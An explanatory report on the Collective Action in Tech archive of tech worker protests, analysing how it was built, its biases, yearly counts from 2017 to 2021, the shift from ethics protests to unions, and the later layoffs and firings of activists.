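# What the Collective Action in Tech archive shows about tech worker activism over time

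## How the archive was built and what it counts

Collective Action in Tech (CAIT) is a volunteer-run American nonprofit that supports labor organizing in the technology industry. It is best known for its public archive of collective actions by tech workers, which has 506 entries dated from March 1969 to April 2022. A collective action is a step that workers take together to press a demand, such as an open letter, a walkout, a strike or a union drive. The oldest entry is about Computer People for Peace, a group that opposed the Vietnam War and gathered 320 signatures against the military's use of technology. The newest is about a walkout by about 100 Amazon warehouse workers in Shakopee, Minnesota, over pay and time off for Eid.

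The archive defines a tech worker as anyone who works for a tech company, in any role. This includes software engineers, warehouse staff, content moderators, rideshare drivers and cafeteria workers employed by a contractor on a tech campus. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* that they knew of no more comprehensive record of collective actions by tech workers. Collective Action in Tech counts four academic publications and dozens of news articles that have drawn on the archive.

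### Who began it, and why

JS Tan conceived the archive. Tan had worked in the industry and helped organize colleagues at Microsoft, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers*, and ran the project with Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya, a sociologist who was then a PhD candidate at the University of California, Berkeley. Nedzhvetskaya now appears to publish as Natalia Luka. MIT DUSP's *JS Tan ILR Review Article* lists a Natalia Luka of Berkeley as Tan's co-author on a 2025 study of tech worker activism. The shared university, subject and collaborator are strong but circumstantial evidence that they are the same person.

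The project's repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and data, was created on 29 March 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Five months earlier, thousands of Google employees had walked out over the company's handling of sexual misconduct. Collective Action in Tech later wrote that its founders started from the idea that tech workers, "and not media or management", should define their own movement. Their method doesn't fully fit that idea, because an event can enter the archive only after a news publication has reported it.

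### From news report to entry

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) describe searching NexisUni, a news database, for coverage of the computing and information technology industry in which a word for collective action (such as "protest", "petition", "strike", "union" or "lawsuit") appeared within 25 words of a word for employment ("employee", "worker", "contract", "labor"). They also relied on Google Alerts, reporters who cover tech labor and a network of organizers inside the industry to keep the archive current. Anyone could submit an event through an online form, but only about 5% of entries came from the public.

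A reported event still had to meet the founders' criteria. At least two employees had to see themselves as a group with a shared cause, and the cause had to matter to people with no job or financial stake at the company. The group had to take its cause to colleagues outside the group or to the public, so an internal petition could count, but only if a journalist reported on it. Management could not have started the action. Participants had to work in the industry or have left it within the past year, although academics who study technology and students preparing for tech jobs could also qualify. A lawsuit counted only if it had class action status or led to further collective action.

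Each accepted event became a dated entry with a short description, a link and codes assigned by the maintainers. *What Tech Workers Talk about When They Talk about Collective Action* (Anonymous and Chau, 2023) lists eleven codes for type of employment, including "white collar workers", "contract workers", "gig workers", "interns" and "open source community", and one entry can have several. Other tags mark the subject. Collective Action in Tech (2020) used a "coronavirus" tag to identify pandemic actions, and Boag and colleagues used an "ethics" tag to choose the entries they studied.

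The archive's entry for 6 December 2018 describes a letter that twenty subcontractors at Facebook Reality Labs signed to their employer, Filter Digital. Facebook closed its offices on 11 holidays a year, but Filter observed only five of them, so the workers had to use six of their ten days of paid leave to cover the rest. Nine days earlier, Google employees had published an open letter demanding that the company stop work on Project Dragonfly, a search engine that would have let the Chinese government censor results. As an illustration, the table applies the archive's categories to both descriptions. It does not reproduce the archive's stored codes.

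| | Facebook subcontractors, 6 December 2018 | Google employees, 27 November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of action | Letter to the employer | Open letter |
| Type of worker | Contract | White-collar, in-house |
| Precarious | Yes | No |
| Issue | Labor (holidays, paid leave) | Ethics (censorship, surveillance) |

White-collar workers are people in office jobs, such as engineers and designers. CAIT's report for 2021 calls them office workers. CAIT uses "precarious" to cover gig, contract and blue-collar workers. An ethics issue is a demand about what the company makes, whom it sells to or how it affects outsiders. A labor issue is a demand about the workers' own pay, benefits, conditions, job security or union rights.

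These categories overlap, so percentages by worker type or by issue may not add up to 100. For example, an engineer on a temporary contract is both white-collar and precarious. In June 2019, Google employees protested at a shareholder meeting against both sexual harassment at work and the company's Chinese search engine.

### Which companies belong

*Collective Action in Tech* (Tan and Nedzhvetskaya, 2020) defines the industry in its repository notes as companies "whose core business is information technology" and excludes "adjacent industries such as gaming and digital media". In practice, the maintainers applied this definition loosely. Activision Blizzard, a video game publisher, appears at least twice in 2022, once for a new union of 34 employees and once for a planned walkout over the end of its vaccine mandate. Collective Action in Tech's report for 2021 includes The New York Times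 and the broadcaster NPR among the year's 12 new tech unions.

There is a case for including the Times, because its Tech Guild represents technical staff who do the same work as engineers elsewhere. But that defines tech workers by occupation, while the written rule defines them by employer, and the two definitions give different totals. Excluding the two media companies would reduce the number of new unions from 12 to ten, a fall of a sixth. CAIT itself gave the number for the same year as 14 when it announced its change of mission. Choices of this kind can change the totals for small categories, such as new unions, the most.

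A loose inclusion rule distorts a trend less than one that changes over time. If the maintainers had excluded game workers' actions in 2018 but included them by 2022, part of any increase between those years would come from the change in the rule. The list doesn't record rejected events, so nobody can tell from the list alone whether the rule changed.

The founders' largest decision about scope, which they made openly, was to count online retailers as tech companies. This brings in Amazon's warehouses. In 2020 Amazon workers took more actions than those at Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple combined, according to Collective Action in Tech's report for that year. A list of software companies alone would show far fewer strikes over safety and hazard pay in 2020. The meaning of "tech worker" also varies between publications by the same people. *Unlikely Organizers* (Tan, Luka and Mazo, 2025)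 reserves the term for professionals such as software engineers and product managers, so its findings do not apply to the drivers and warehouse staff whose actions make up much of the archive.

### One entry, any number of people

The archive counts each action as one entry, regardless of how many people took part. The Google walkout of 1 November 2018 is one entry, although its organizers counted more than 20,000 employees and contractors, about a fifth of the company's workforce (Segarra, 2018). The letter by 20 Facebook subcontractors five weeks later is also one entry. If one year had a single walkout by 20,000 people and the next had three petitions with ten signatures each, the number of entries would triple while the number of participants fell from 20,000 to 30.

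An entry also doesn't always correspond to one event. An entry from June 2018 covers "at least 15 strikes and protests" by food delivery workers in China, while the campaign for a union at Amazon's Staten Island warehouses has at least six entries between October 2021 and April 2022, for petitions, a walkout, a ruling on signatures and the winning vote. Some events seem to appear twice. Two entries for 19 July 2019 describe the same drivers' protest at Uber's headquarters, and two for 3 February 2022 report the same new union at Nava, a company that builds software for government services. When Boag and colleagues split up the entries that combined several actions in a set of 139 on ethics, they ended up with 150. The totals CAIT reported for 2019 and 2020 differ by five, a gap that could come from combined, split or duplicate entries.

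The archive does not record organizing that stays private. Nava's employees organized for two years before they announced their union, and the archive records those two years as a single date. CAIT warned in its report for 2020 that fewer public actions need not mean less organizing, and suggested that organizers might do well to build a base first and rely less on public protest. If they took that advice, the archive would count fewer actions even as the movement grew stronger.

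The archive excludes individual acts by design. *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) uses American newspapers instead, so that it can include people who quit in protest or blew the whistle alone. It identifies 153 worker actions in 11,859 articles about Google and Microsoft. Anonymous leaks and whistleblowing made up 22% of these actions, the same share as petitions and other quiet internal protests. A list of collective actions may therefore miss a good part of what tech workers do to resist their employers, at least at these two companies.

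### Who gets into the news

The archive's founders acknowledge selection bias, meaning that some actions are more likely than others to be reported and recorded. They searched only in English, and they expected newspapers to favor some places and some politics over others. Through 2020, 72% of the archive's actions took place in the United States, in Canada or online, and seven American companies accounted for 58%. The maintainers opened the archive to public submissions partly to correct this bias, but submissions made up only 5% of entries, too few to change much.

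The archive also underrepresents blue-collar workers. Boag and colleagues found 1.7 entries tagged white-collar for every one tagged blue-collar, even though Amazon's warehouses alone employ a vast workforce. CAIT believed it had missed many actions by Amazon warehouse workers, especially outside the United States. About half of the white-collar entries carry the ethics tag, compared with fewer than one in eleven of the blue-collar entries, so missing warehouse protests make tech activism look more concerned with ethics than it was.

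Anonymous and Chau matched the archive's entries since 2007 with discussions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and found 58,984 comments. Ten actions, all in the United States, drew 47% of the comments. Actions without blue-collar, contract or gig workers received 4.5 times as many comments as actions that involved them. These figures measure one forum's interest in events already in the archive, not how likely an event is to be included. But an English-language editor is probably also less likely to include a strike by couriers in Mendoza than a letter by engineers in California.

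Reporters' attention also shifts over time, which is harder to correct for than a constant bias. CAIT pointed out that 47% of New York Times stories in 2020 mentioned the pandemic, which may have reduced coverage of other protests. Abdalla could not tell whether the drop in reported actions at Google and Microsoft after 2019 reflected fewer actions or less coverage. Only 21 of the 506 entries predate 2007, too few to support any claim about how active tech workers were in the 1980s or 1990s.

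### From archive to organizing

CAIT moved further beyond archiving in early 2022, when the archive held a little over 481 actions. Collective Action in Tech (2020) had already asked workers to send in their own accounts of organizing, and the archive had grown into a small publication. The editors now wrote that "simply archiving the movement would never be enough" to convey its lessons. They launched Embedded Organizers, a program that paired experienced labor organizers with new union drives and paid the organizers a small stipend, and a Tech Union Compendium, a directory of the tech unions that had gone public in the United States.

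The entries stopped soon afterwards. The maintainers last updated the public list on 18 March 2023, but its newest entry is the Shakopee walkout of 29 April 2022. A notice on the repository says they have deprecated it and moved the database to another system. No later entries have been found. Abdalla plots the archive's data "until 2023", which may reflect the date of the last update, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022), an entry in a directory of civic technology projects, lists the archive as "put to rest" at 506 actions. The organization is still active. The timing suggests that the volunteers spent their time organizing instead of cataloguing, and the gap after April 2022 is not evidence that tech workers became less active.

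CAIT has openly taken a side from the start. Its original goals included building "worker power in tech", and it now describes itself as a counter-power to the tech and AI industry. Still, the archive includes more than victories and causes the group likes. It lists a vote in which Amazon technicians in Delaware rejected a union by 21 to 6, and a manifesto that around 600 Google employees signed against the company's vaccine mandate. Entries link to published reports, so outsiders can check them.

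The partisanship shows more in the wording, as when one entry refers to contract terms that Uber "crammed down these drivers' throats". A researcher who codes grievances or outcomes from the descriptions alone will pick up some of that slant. The maintainers' contacts probably also affect which events are recorded, since organizers in a network hear first about workplaces where they already know people.

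## Yearly counts and the balance of demands, 2017 to 2021

The archive has 12 entries for 2017, 41 for 2018 and 116 for 2019. The number peaks at 127 in 2020 and falls to 111 in 2021. These totals come from the dated entries in the last public list that Tan and Nedzhvetskaya maintained. Totals published earlier differ slightly because volunteers kept adding older events.

Collective Action in Tech's two founders published their first totals in The Guardian's *What we learned from over a decade of tech activism* in December 2019. They counted more than a hundred actions that year, almost triple the number in 2018 and nine times the number in 2017. In its report for 2020, Collective Action in Tech counted 114 actions in 2019 and 119 in 2020. Progressive International reprinted the report as *2020* in February 2021. The Wall Street Examiner's *Tech Workers Unite!*, an undated chart text that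 uses the same data, gives slightly higher numbers. Collective Action in Tech's count for 2021, 69 actions, covers only the United States.

| Source | Scope | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian, December 2019 | Worldwide | about 12 (implied) | just under 40 (implied) | over 100 | | |
| Collective Action in Tech, report for 2020 | Worldwide | | | 114 | 119 | |
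| The Wall Street Examiner, undated | Worldwide | | 68 for 2015–2018 together | 115 | 124 | |
| Collective Action in Tech, report for 2021 | United States | | | | | 69 |
| Tan and Nedzhvetskaya, list updated March 2023 | Worldwide | 12 | 41 | 116 | 127 | 111 |

The last list uses the same scope for both years and shows a 13% fall from 2020 to 2021. The fall from 119 to 69 is 42%, but those two counts differ in scope. About two dozen of the last list's entries for 2021 describe actions outside North America, and others took place online or were added late. Late additions matter most for the newest year. After the first report, the total for 2020 grew by eight and the total for 2019 by two.

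### How much of the rise is real

The count nearly tripled between 2018 and 2019, but the archive itself began only in March 2019. From then on the founders could log protests as reporters covered them, while for earlier years they had to search for past coverage. The list has 15 entries for the last quarter of 2018, then 12, 30 and 42 for the first three quarters of 2019. Some of the increase after March probably comes from closer tracking.

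The change in how entries were collected doesn't explain all of the increase in 2019. January to March 2019 has 12 entries, compared with five in the same months of 2018, and the founders gathered nearly all of both sets in retrospect. Two campaigns also added entries that summer. Californian legislators were debating AB5, a bill to make rideshare drivers employees, and the drivers' campaign for it led to at least three entries. Staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft prepared to join the global climate strike of 20 September, which led to three more.

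Abdalla's newspaper count is a useful check because it applies the same search to every year, so it isn't distorted by a starting date. Reported actions at Google and Microsoft peaked in the late 2010s, and workers at both were most active from 2015 onward. This suggests that activism really did rise among staff at these two large software companies, but the count can't confirm a rise among couriers and warehouse workers because it leaves them out.

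Abdalla found a downturn at Google and Microsoft after 2019, while the archive's yearly count reached a record in 2020. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because Amazon's workers were the most active in the archive that year and Abdalla's count does not include Amazon.

Comparisons become less reliable the further back they go. Anway, a Harvard law student who reviewed CAIT's report for 2021, noted that over 80% of the past decade's American actions had occurred since 2019, and that 2012 had only one. The only American entry for 2012 in the last list is the day Wikipedia, Reddit and other websites went dark over anti-piracy bills, which was a protest by websites more than by their employees. It is hard to believe that American tech workers did nothing else together that year, and such a low baseline makes any later growth look enormous.

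### The famous protests of 2018

Many of the best-known tech protests happened in 2018, though the archive has barely a third as many entries for that year as for 2019. For the four weeks from late May, it records the campaign at Google against Project Maven, a Pentagon drone program, and letters at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce against work for immigration agencies or the police. Google workers walked out on 1 November, a week after The New York Times reported that the company had protected three executives accused of sexual misconduct.

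The walkout was the largest of these protests. It was about how Google treated its own workers, not about its products, which makes it a labor action under the definitions used here. It also led to three more entries in the archive. In April 2019 two Google employees held a town hall about retaliation against organizers, which hundreds of colleagues attended or watched. A sit-in followed on 1 May, and a week later an open letter demanded that Alphabet's chief executive meet the walkout's demands. Together these three entries add more to the yearly totals than the walkout itself. A year after the walkout, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that some of the walkout's organizers had moved on to fight at the federal level against mandatory arbitration clauses, which keep employees' disputes out of court.

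Most of the other entries for 2018 are far less famous. Drivers for Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, struck for six days in the city of Shaodong over a change to their bonuses. Oracle employees in South Korea sat outside their main office for more than 50 days after 19 rounds of talks failed. Drivers for Uber and its rivals in Kenya struck for nine days, until Uber signed an agreement on pricing.

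Anonymous and Chau's study of Hacker News suggests why engineers remember the first group and not the second. Nine of the ten archived actions with the most comments involved mainly white-collar workers. The exception was a protest over tips at Instacart, a grocery delivery company. Five of the ten involved open letters, and four took place at the largest tech companies. The highest-ranked action outside the United States was 23rd, with 606 comments. In that action, workers at an iPhone factory in India wrecked equipment and offices over unpaid wages.

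The researchers also estimated the effects of three characteristics together: whether precarious workers took part, whether the action was American, and whether it concerned one of five large companies. Precarious workers' involvement was associated with far fewer comments, and the involvement of one of the five companies with far more. American actions had 1.9 times as many comments as others in the raw data, but an American location added only a little in the combined estimate, so much of the raw difference probably reflects who was protesting and against which company. The forum's readers may simply discuss people like themselves. But programmers and the reporters who cover them also influence how people commonly see tech activism, and a view based on these ten actions would leave out most of the archive.

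### Who acted, and for what

The founders made a similar complaint about the mainstream press in 2019. According to The Guardian, precarious workers, such as warehouse pickers, rideshare drivers and service staff, led 57% of reported actions from 2006 to 2019, but 74% of those before 2019. White-collar, full-time staff took the lead for the first time in 2019. Together with the yearly totals, these two shares imply that precarious workers led about 40% of actions that year.

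White-collar and precarious workers made different demands. Among white-collar workers, the largest share of actions (36%) concerned what the founders called external issues, such as climate change, political advertising and contracts with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Working conditions came next at 18%, then discrimination at 16%. Among precarious workers, 53% of actions concerned pay and benefits and 35% concerned working conditions. White-collar workers mostly sent open letters to management, while precarious workers struck or walked off the job.

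Money is a plausible reason for the difference. Irene Knapp, an engineer who left Google in September 2019, told the Los Angeles Times that high salaries put people in the industry in a rare position to stand firm on ethics. A courier whose rate per delivery has just fallen has a more urgent demand. The division is not strict, though. Whole Foods workers wrote an open letter opposing their parent company Amazon's ties to ICE, and Microsoft employees shared their salaries in a spreadsheet to press for pay transparency.

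Some actions involved both groups. Engineers from Amazon's headquarters flew to Minnesota in July 2019 to support a strike by warehouse workers, and more than 900 Google workers signed a letter objecting to the company's treatment of its temporary staff. The founders argued that both groups were protesting against the exploitation of vulnerable people, and that low wages are themselves an ethical problem for society. That is a reasonable moral position, but using it as a coding rule would hide the difference in their own figures.

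The shares for each group also allow a rough estimate of the share of actions in the whole archive that concerned external issues. This assumes that each action had one issue and that the issue shares cover the same years as the 57% figure. White-collar workers led 43% of actions, and 36% of those concerned external issues, which is 15.5% of all actions. Pay and conditions account for 88% of precarious workers' actions, so at most 12% concerned external issues, which adds at most 6.8% of all actions.

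- External issues: at most 15.5% + 6.8%, or about 22% of all actions.
- Pay and benefits: at least 53% of 57%, or about 30%.
- Pay, benefits and working conditions together: at least 58%.

On these assumptions, labor demands clearly outnumber ethical ones. The assumption about dates is the weakest, because the founders didn't state which years the issue shares cover. If the shares cover only 2019, when precarious workers led about 40% of actions, the maximum for external issues rises to about 26% and the minimum for pay drops to about 21%, so either could be larger.

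### Whether ethics was the leading cause

In Collective Action in Tech's analysis of the pandemic, student researcher Ewen Dai wrote that ethics had been the dominant reason for collective action in previous years. That cannot be true if external issues were at most 22% of actions and pay was at least 30%. Both claims are based on the same archive, so either the coding or the years covered must differ.

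The choice of categories alone could produce the conflict. Dai's analysis divides labor demands into working conditions, pay and benefits, and unfair labor practices, but treats ethics as a single category. If ethics accounted for 35% of actions and each labor category for 20%, ethics would be the most common category even though labor demands made up 60% of actions.

The word "ethics" may also cover more than "external issues" did. Boag and colleagues found the archive's ethics tag on about half of the white-collar entries, well above the founders' 36%. Their data run to a later date, which could explain some of the gap, but a wider definition is at least as likely. Because the tags overlap, one analyst might also count a protest under ethics that another counts under discrimination.

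The choice of comparison years matters because the mix of demands changed quickly. Based on their descriptions, about 11 of the 41 entries for 2018 (27%) concern the effects of technology or business on outsiders, compared with about 40 of 116 (34%) for 2019. About half of those 40 concern American immigration enforcement. An analyst who took "previous years" to mean mainly 2019 would be using a period when ethical concerns were near their peak, while an average since 2006 would include many years of strikes at Amazon's German warehouses and Foxconn's Chinese factories.

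Both shares exceed the ceilings calculated above, and one reason may be that some people in the archive belong to neither group of workers. Students were behind at least seven of the 2019 ethics entries, including protests at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon against Palantir, a data analysis company that works for ICE. Open-source developers and academics were behind others. Whether a campus petition counts as tech worker activism is debatable, and leaving out such entries would bring the 2019 share below 30%.

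Abdalla's count has the same problem with categories. The most common cause at Google and Microsoft is the "worker environment", meaning pay, benefits and employment status, which accounts for 28% of actions. Diversity and identity follow at 16%, then opposition to war and support for Palestinians at 14%, and sexual harassment at 10%. Labor issues lead even at these two companies, which are known for ethical protest. However, the count divides ethical causes into several categories. It also includes lawsuits, which made up 16% of actions and were among the most common types of action before 2015. Overall, the evidence suggests that labor demands are the larger group across the archive, although ethics was probably the largest single cause among white-collar workers around 2019.

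### The pandemic year

In 2020 the balance moved sharply toward safety at work. When Dai analyzed the archive, 43 of its 107 actions for the year (40%) concerned the coronavirus. Vice's *COVID-19 Surges Are Driving Tech Worker Strikes and Protests* reported 43 of 117 (37%). Most of these actions took place between March and May. The archive has 21 entries of all kinds for March, more than for all of 2017.

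Amazon's warehouses were central to tech workers' protests over Covid-19 in 2020. Three-quarters of that year's actions at Amazon concerned the virus, according to Collective Action in Tech. On 30 March, workers on Staten Island walked out to demand that the company close and clean their building after several colleagues tested positive. Estimates of the turnout ranged from 62 to more than 100. Amazon fired one of the organizers, and the workers walked out again the following week. In France, a union sued over safety at six warehouses, and the courts made Amazon halt operations for five days with workers on full pay.

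Over 80% of the coronavirus actions took place in person, compared with about half of the others. This seems surprising, since the disease was contagious. Dai suggested that people who already had to work in unsafe buildings added little to their risk by protesting outside them. Vice suggested that these workers could put the most pressure on a company in person. Both explanations fit the data, but neither Dai nor Vice asked the protesters why they chose to protest in person.

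Events at Facebook in June 2020 show the difference in workers' positions. Employees working from home held a virtual walkout over the company's handling of President Trump's posts about the George Floyd protests. A week later, nine current and former content moderators, who worked for contractors, published a message of support. They wrote that they would have joined if they could, but that if they walked out they could be fined, lose income and even lose their right to stay in the country.

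That walkout belongs to the year's other large group, actions explicitly against racism. The archive had none in 2018, two in 2019, and 19 in 2020, when they made up 16% of the total. CAIT included the open letter that 2,695 Google employees signed after the company fired Timnit Gebru, a Black researcher who studied the ethics of AI. The letter could equally count as a labor action about a dismissal or an ethics action about AI research. The category's boundaries are loose, but the jump from two to 19 is too large to be the result of coding choices.

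If no action belonged to both groups, the virus and racism account for 62 of the 119 actions from 2020 in CAIT's report. That leaves 57 on other subjects, about half as many as in 2019, when 112 of 114 actions were about something other than racism and none were about the virus. Part of this drop is relabeling, since a warehouse worker who would have asked for a raise in 2019 might have asked for hazard pay in 2020. The drop is still a reason not to read the similar totals, 114 and 119, as a sign that the movement had leveled off.

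White-collar actions dropped significantly in 2020, while actions by precarious workers kept increasing. CAIT suggested two reasons. Remote work had separated office workers from one another, and Google and Amazon had retaliated against activists in 2019 and early 2020, including by firing some. Remote work is the weaker explanation, because American office workers became more active again in 2021, when many were still at home. Retaliation fits the timing of the drop better, although it doesn't explain the recovery either.

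### The reversal in 2021

In the United States, the 2020 pattern reversed in 2021. Collective Action in Tech found that office workers organized at a higher rate than the year before, and that the whole decline in American actions came from workers outside offices. Coronavirus protests by warehouse workers and content moderators had subsided. Total American activity was below its 2019 peak but well above that of earlier years.

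For the first time in recent years, smaller companies had more actions than Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft combined. This was because activity at those five dropped, while activity elsewhere stayed about the same as in the previous two years. Alphabet still had 12 reported actions, and Apple's employees, who had rarely protested in public, wrote open letters on pay equity, remote work and support for Palestinians.

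The founders told MIT Technology Review that the American numbers had changed partly because workers had turned from open letters, which can be fairly quick to write, to forming unions, which takes much longer. Workers could therefore have put more effort into actions that produced fewer entries in the archive.

Couriers outside the United States continued to protest. Riders for Gorillas, a grocery delivery company in Berlin, held a series of unannounced strikes over firings and long probation periods. In Greece, the food delivery platform eFood announced in September that it would turn contract workers into freelancers. Its riders protested, and thousands of customers deleted the app. The company then promised to hire all its contract workers directly, but the riders still held their planned 24-hour strike.

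## From ethics protests to unions, and the layoff years

The number of new tech unions in the United States more than doubled in 2021, while the number of public protests fell. For 2020, Collective Action in Tech listed 13 new organizations worldwide. Five were American unions, and four appear to be works councils, which represent employees inside a single company. For 2021, it counted 12 new American unions, or 14 in a later post.

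Office workers formed 10 of the 12 new unions, at employers such as Change.org and Code for America. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was the only one of the five largest tech companies on the list. Tan told MIT Technology Review that most of the new unions were at smaller employers, where workers face fewer barriers to organizing. Unions at Glitch, a software company, and at two Spotify subsidiaries, Gimlet Media and The Ringer, also won contracts in 2021. Glitch and Gimlet staff had unionized in March 2020, so they waited at least nine months for a contract.

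The founders thought workers had turned from open letters to unions. Tech workers wrote 31 open letters in 2020, but Collective Action in Tech saw little evidence that employers consistently met the demands in such letters. Nedzhvetskaya thought workers had become more realistic since 2018 about what organizing involves. The union counts fit this explanation, but of the companies whose staff wrote the famous letters, only Alphabet had a new union. Most of the new members were probably different people, so the counts don't show that the letter writers came to prefer unions.

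### What a minority union can do

An American union normally gains the right to bargain by winning a majority in an election overseen by the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency. Workers can join a minority union, which has not won a majority, and pay dues, but the employer can refuse to negotiate a contract with it. The Alphabet Workers Union, a minority union that started in January 2021, organized many of that year's reported actions at Alphabet. The Communications Workers of America, a national union, trains the Alphabet union's members. One organizer told 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site, that winning demands through campaigns would eventually persuade thousands more people to join.

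In 2025, as part of the union's campaign on layoffs, more than 2,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to improve severance pay and to exhaust voluntary buyouts before laying anyone off. Google offered thousands of buyouts that year, after the union had begun its campaign for job security. Scheiber (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Despite Crackdown on Activism, Tech Employees Are Still Picking Fights* that the company denied the campaign had influenced it. Google has a reason to deny it, but the order of events doesn't prove the union right, since companies without unions use buyouts too.

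In July 2026, union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures to Google's chief executive while more than 100 employees rallied outside its headquarters, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026) reports that the demands again included voluntary exits before layoffs and guaranteed severance. The workers had to ask again because they had no contract, which could have made the 2025 buyouts a binding rule.

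### From ethics to labor at the same company

Tan and colleagues tested whether protests over ethics lead to labor organizing among tech professionals. They found that workers' social activism made labor activism at the same company more likely six months to a year later. Social activism includes protests over military or immigration contracts, so it roughly matches the archive's ethics issues. Labor activism is about "bread-and-butter" issues such as pay and job security.

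The test uses a lagged regression, which relates an outcome in one period to a possible cause in an earlier one. In an invented example, 100 records each cover one company for half a year, and employees held an ethics protest in 20 of them. A labor action followed in the next half-year in 8 of those 20 (40%) and in 8 of the 80 without a protest (10%). The labor actions cannot have caused the protests, because the protests came first. But something else could have caused both, as we can see by separating the same 100 records by company size.

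| Invented example | Labor action after an ethics protest | Labor action without an ethics protest |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Small companies | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0 of 64 (0%) |
| All companies | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Here the protests make no difference. The gap between 40% and 10% appears only because most of the protests happened at large companies, where labor actions were common anyway. A regression can remove this error by holding size constant, in effect comparing large companies with large ones and small with small. It can do this only for characteristics the researchers have measured.

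Tan and colleagues propose an explanation for their result. Tech professionals want their work to benefit society, so they protest when they think it does harm. Protesting creates solidarity among participants but also brings them into conflict with management. They then start to see themselves as workers with a boss and organize over their own working conditions.

In 2018, for example, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter decided to remove a campaign for a satirical comic, "Always Punch Nazis", after complaints from the right. Employees objected and got the decision reversed, but this and other disputes led them to start a union drive, which succeeded in February 2020. In KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026), a Google product manager describes a similar path. The manager kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza, then objected to Google's part in it, and now helps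 organize the Tech Workers Coalition, a volunteer labor group.

Interviews with other organizers also suggest that conflict with management can lead to labor organizing. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues interviewed 44 American organizers from 28 workplaces for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025). Two of them traced their union drives to the firing of colleagues who had challenged management. But the study included only people who were already organizers, so it cannot show how often a firing frightened people into silence instead.

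### Other explanations for the pattern

Company size is a concern in the actual archive as well as in the invented example, because a few large companies account for much of the archive. To address this, researchers can hold size constant or compare each company with itself at other times.

Press attention is harder to control for. An ethics protest may attract reporters, who then notice a later pay dispute at the same company that they would otherwise have missed. In data drawn from news reports, labor activism would then seem to increase after a protest even if workers behaved as before. The delay of six months to a year doesn't rule this out, because a reporter with sources at Google will probably keep using them.

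A change in management could also cause both an ethics protest and a union drive. One organizer whom Sum and colleagues interviewed worked for a company that had supported abortion rights but, after an acquisition, withdrew support for employees who had to travel to another state for care. A new owner like this could provoke a protest in the spring and a union drive in the fall, even if the protest did not contribute to the drive. Comparing the company with itself at other times would not separate the protest's effect from the new owner's, because the change of owner happens at the same time as the protest.

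Outside unions may also explain part of the increase. The Communications Workers of America, the Teamsters and the Office and Professional Employees International Union have all started coordinated efforts to organize tech. If they choose companies where staff have already protested, labor activism will follow ethical activism partly because experienced organizers have arrived. That would be consistent with the proposed sequence but add a step to it.

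The study matches protests and labor actions by company, but the protesters and the organizers may not be the same people. Axios' *The year labor organizing came to tech* (2022) reports that Amazon warehouse workers, Apple Store staff and video game testers led that year's union drives, while engineers and other headquarters staff mostly stayed away. Tan and colleagues reduce this problem by studying only professionals, but two groups of professionals at a company as large as Google may never have met.

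The economic downturn is the easiest rival explanation to reject for the years before 2022. *Tech Worker Organizing*, an earlier working paper (Tan et al., 2023), concluded that the downturn did not cause the shift toward labor activism between 2017 and 2022. The union counts support this conclusion, because the 12 new unions of 2021 formed while employers were still short of staff. The working paper attributed the shift to growing organizing networks and expertise, while the 2025 study emphasizes solidarity and conflict. Both explanations can be true, since protests help people build networks. But if expertise matters most, training such as CAIT's Embedded Organizers program should produce unions even at companies with no history of protest.

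The causal claim is plausible. The events happened in the right order, and several workers describe the steps that Tan and colleagues propose. Among the alternative explanations, the evidence is weakest against a shared cause, such as a change in management.

### The layoffs and the firings

The public archive ends in April 2022, before the mass layoffs late that year, so it cannot measure their effect. Tech companies cut more than 120,000 jobs in 2022. They cut over half a million more between the start of 2023 and May 2025, according to Washington Post reporting in the Daily Herald's *Big Tech takes a harder line against worker activism, political dissent*. Between 2023 and 2025, job postings for key tech roles such as software developers fell more than twice as fast as postings for other office jobs.

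This took away much of individual engineers' power to change their employers' decisions. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), Tan explained that engineers had been able to leave a bad job for another one, so companies gave them perks and often acted on their progressive values. Higher interest rates made companies less willing to spend on staff. Tan also argued that employers cut diversity, AI ethics and content moderation teams partly to weaken activism. The cuts did fall on such teams, but a company trying to save money may also start with teams that bring in no revenue.

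A layoff can damage a union drive whatever the employer's motive, as happened at Twitter. In early 2022, a group of employees who called themselves the Starlings were secretly recording which colleagues supported a union and building toward a majority. Elon Musk then bought the company, and the first round of layoffs cut half the staff. According to Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026), the cuts fell heavily on teams where the union had organizers. The employee directory also went offline, so the organizers lost an easy way to see who was left.

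Some companies also fired people for protesting. Google dismissed more than 50 workers in 2024 over protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had occupied workspaces and made colleagues feel unsafe. Microsoft fired four employees in a single week over protests against its work for the Israeli military, according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Greek newspaper To Vima. When Google dropped its commitment not to use AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, its internal message boards were remarkably quiet, people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post.

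Sum and colleagues describe less visible ways that unions fail. During mass layoffs, one company learned of union activity and shut down its internal Slack, a workplace chat service, for several weeks. A startup lost its funding after its union campaign became public, and managers told staff that voting for the union would probably put the company out of business. Some owners sold companies in a way that let the buyer treat the staff as new hires and ignore their union. Google's workers had asked for buyouts as a protection, but buyouts can also deprive a union of its members. One union dissolved after the company offered every employee a buyout and most of them took it.

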